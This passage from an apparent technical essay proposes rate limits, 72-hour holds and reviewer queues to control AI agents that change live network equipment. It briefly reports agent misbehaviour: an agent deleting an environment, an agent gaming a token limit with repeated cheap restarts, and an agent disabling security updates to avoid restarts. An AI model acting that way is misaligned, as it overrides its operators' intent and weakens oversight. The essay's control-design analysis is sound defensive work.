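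A single undo should pass the gate immediately and without penalty, but the total still needs a limit in case a faulty monitor triggers the reversal of every change. The shared bucket limits the agents to changes affecting at most 50 routers in any ten minutes. If the timers are set to restore many more than that, the monitor is probably wrong, and somebody should check before the rest go ahead.

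### Delaying what nobody can undo

A token requirement, however high, is not enough protection for an act such as erasing the only copy of a configuration, because one mistake is permanent. The gate should hold such acts for a fixed time and notify someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. A 72-hour hold would cover a weekend, so a request made on Friday evening would still be waiting when staff arrived on Monday.

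The gate can often do the reversible part of the job immediately. For example, it can switch a server off now and delete it three days later, which costs only the storage in the meantime. If the Kiro agent had been subject to this rule, engineers could probably have switched the Cost Explorer environment back on. In security work, the gate should likewise suspend a stolen key at once, but permanent revocation can usually wait.

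A hold works only if somebody reads the notice. If nobody answers within 72 hours, the request should lapse rather than go ahead, at least for actions that could take down a service. Fewer old requests would then pile up, though an agent might resubmit them. The gate should show reviewers how many times the agent has resubmitted a request.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Some changes in this design need a person's approval, and human attention has a speed limit of its own. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average of λ an hour and a reviewer can clear an average of μ an hour. The time each change takes also varies at random. The average time from arrival to decision, including the review itself, is then

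1 / (μ − λ) hours

A reviewer who needs ten minutes for a change can clear 6 an hour.

| Changes arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 59 |
| 6 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 5 changes an hour to 5.9 adds only 18% to the work but makes the average wait ten times as long, because the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy period. These are long-run averages, and a real queue at 5.9 an hour would take weeks to reach them. A second reviewer at the same speed would cut the average wait from 10 hours to about 13 minutes, but even two reviewers can't keep up with 12 changes an hour.

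A reviewer with 59 changes waiting will probably read faster. Spending five minutes on each change instead of ten would clear the backlog, but each change would get half as much scrutiny. Bilal and colleagues warn that people who approve agents' changes can become tired, trust the automation too much or feel pressed for time, and that repeated requests with little information encourage routine approval. They found no long-term study of how people perform when they supervise an AI agent in operations, so it is unclear how quickly this happens.

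The gate can protect reviewers by limiting how many requests reach them. A second token bucket could admit four requests an hour, which would keep the average wait near 30 minutes if requests still arrived more or less at random. The agent would then have to hold back its less important requests. The gate should also attach the information a reviewer needs to each request: the exact change, the results of automatic checks, the plan for a first stage and the conditions for undoing the change. Bilal and colleagues recommend a similar set. Having this information would save reviewers time without requiring them to be less careful.

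### Permission or pace

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners relies mainly on permission and approval. Agents should have only the access that a task requires, and designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree and a person to approve. They also recommend classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility, the same qualities that determine how much a change counts toward the limit in the design above.

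Rate limits appear in only two places, both narrower in scope. The first is a recommendation to limit an agent's use of computing resources, partly to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. The second is in a list of precautions for the underlying systems. Neither limits how quickly an agent may change live equipment.

Permissions don't limit how fast an agent acts. An agent with permission to block addresses can block one or ten thousand without exceeding its permissions. Requiring approval does slow an agent down, but only to the reviewer's speed, which nobody chose as a rate limit. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator who followed that advice strictly wouldn't let an agent edit a border router's policy, and would have less need for a token bucket.

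Bilal and colleagues come closer to asking for a speed cap. They require "bounded action frequency", a narrow set of allowed actions and automatic rollback for agents that continuously detect and repair faults without a person. For less independent agents, they rely on approvals, checks and budgets for time and tool use. Malik's system at Microsoft already has a speed cap, but the paper doesn't give its value.

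Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer that tests whether decisions are still valid and compatible. An operator also needs a separate limit on how many decisions an agent may make, because 20 compatible changes can all be wrong. The limit can't replace the tests, because even two sound changes can conflict.

Little evidence from live systems supports any of this guidance. Bilal and colleagues compared 13 systems in which a language model helped run networks or cloud services. Five could propose changes or make limited ones. No study tested the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

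### Attackers who move at machine speed

The most urgent defences are often small, so having to wait for tokens need not put a defender at a disadvantage against attackers, who now build AI models into their tools to automate reconnaissance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", and in this design those changes use the fewest tokens. An agent with a full bucket could block an attacker's address on 20 routers without waiting.

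The objection is stronger when an attack hits the whole network. The shared bucket would let agents put a block on 40 routers at once, but the other 360 would take six hours, so the operator needs a fast path that a person can open for a few tested actions. An attacker might also set off false alarms to make the agents use up their tokens before the real attack, so some of the allowance should be reserved for containment.

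The same limit restrains an attacker who takes over an agent. With one agent's bucket, the attacker could affect at most 30 routers in 20 minutes. This gives some protection against a visible attack but little against a patient attacker, who can do harm with a single well-chosen change that uses almost none of the bucket.

### Large batches and many small changes

Agents might respond to a cap by bundling changes or by splitting a large change into small ones. Counting each change by the number of devices it affects removes most of the advantage of doing so, because 20 changes that each affect one router use as much of the cap as one change that affects 20 routers.

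Changes can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a site has two links. Removing either one affects nobody because the other still works, but removing both cuts the site off. If the gate checks each removal against the network as it was that morning, both look harmless. The gate has to assess each change against the current network, including changes that are still waiting for confirmation.

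An agent could also learn to prefer changes that use few tokens over better changes that use more. It might restart a router every few minutes, using one token each time, instead of asking to use 15 tokens to replace a faulty policy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example, in which an agent with orders to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts. The fixed allowance for each incident would eventually stop the restarts, but an engineer should also look for repeated repairs of the same fault.

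### Slow agents in an incident

Having to wait may make an agent less useful, but the loss is limited because the gate doesn't restrict reading. The agent can examine logs, test explanations and prepare a repair without waiting, and Bilal and colleagues found the evidence for agents strongest in this kind of work. If the fault is on one router, a full bucket lets the agent fix it immediately.

If a fault affected 100 routers, one agent could repair 20 immediately, but the other 80 would take another 2 hours and 40 minutes and exceed its allowance of 40 tokens for the incident. An engineer who approved the plan after ten minutes could grant the agent enough tokens to finish straight away. If nobody were available at night, customers would have to wait, even though the agent's plan might have been right. An operator who can't accept that delay needs either a person on call or a higher limit,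 which increases the possible loss if the agent is wrong.

Returning an agent's tokens once a change has proved sound would let the total exceed b + rt, and a fault that appeared after the confirmation could spread much further. Raising the limits slowly is a safer way to reward a good record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise widening an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing both after failures. The gate can log how long each change waited and whether customers suffered in the meantime, so that the operator can compare those losses with the harm from bad changes that the limit contained.
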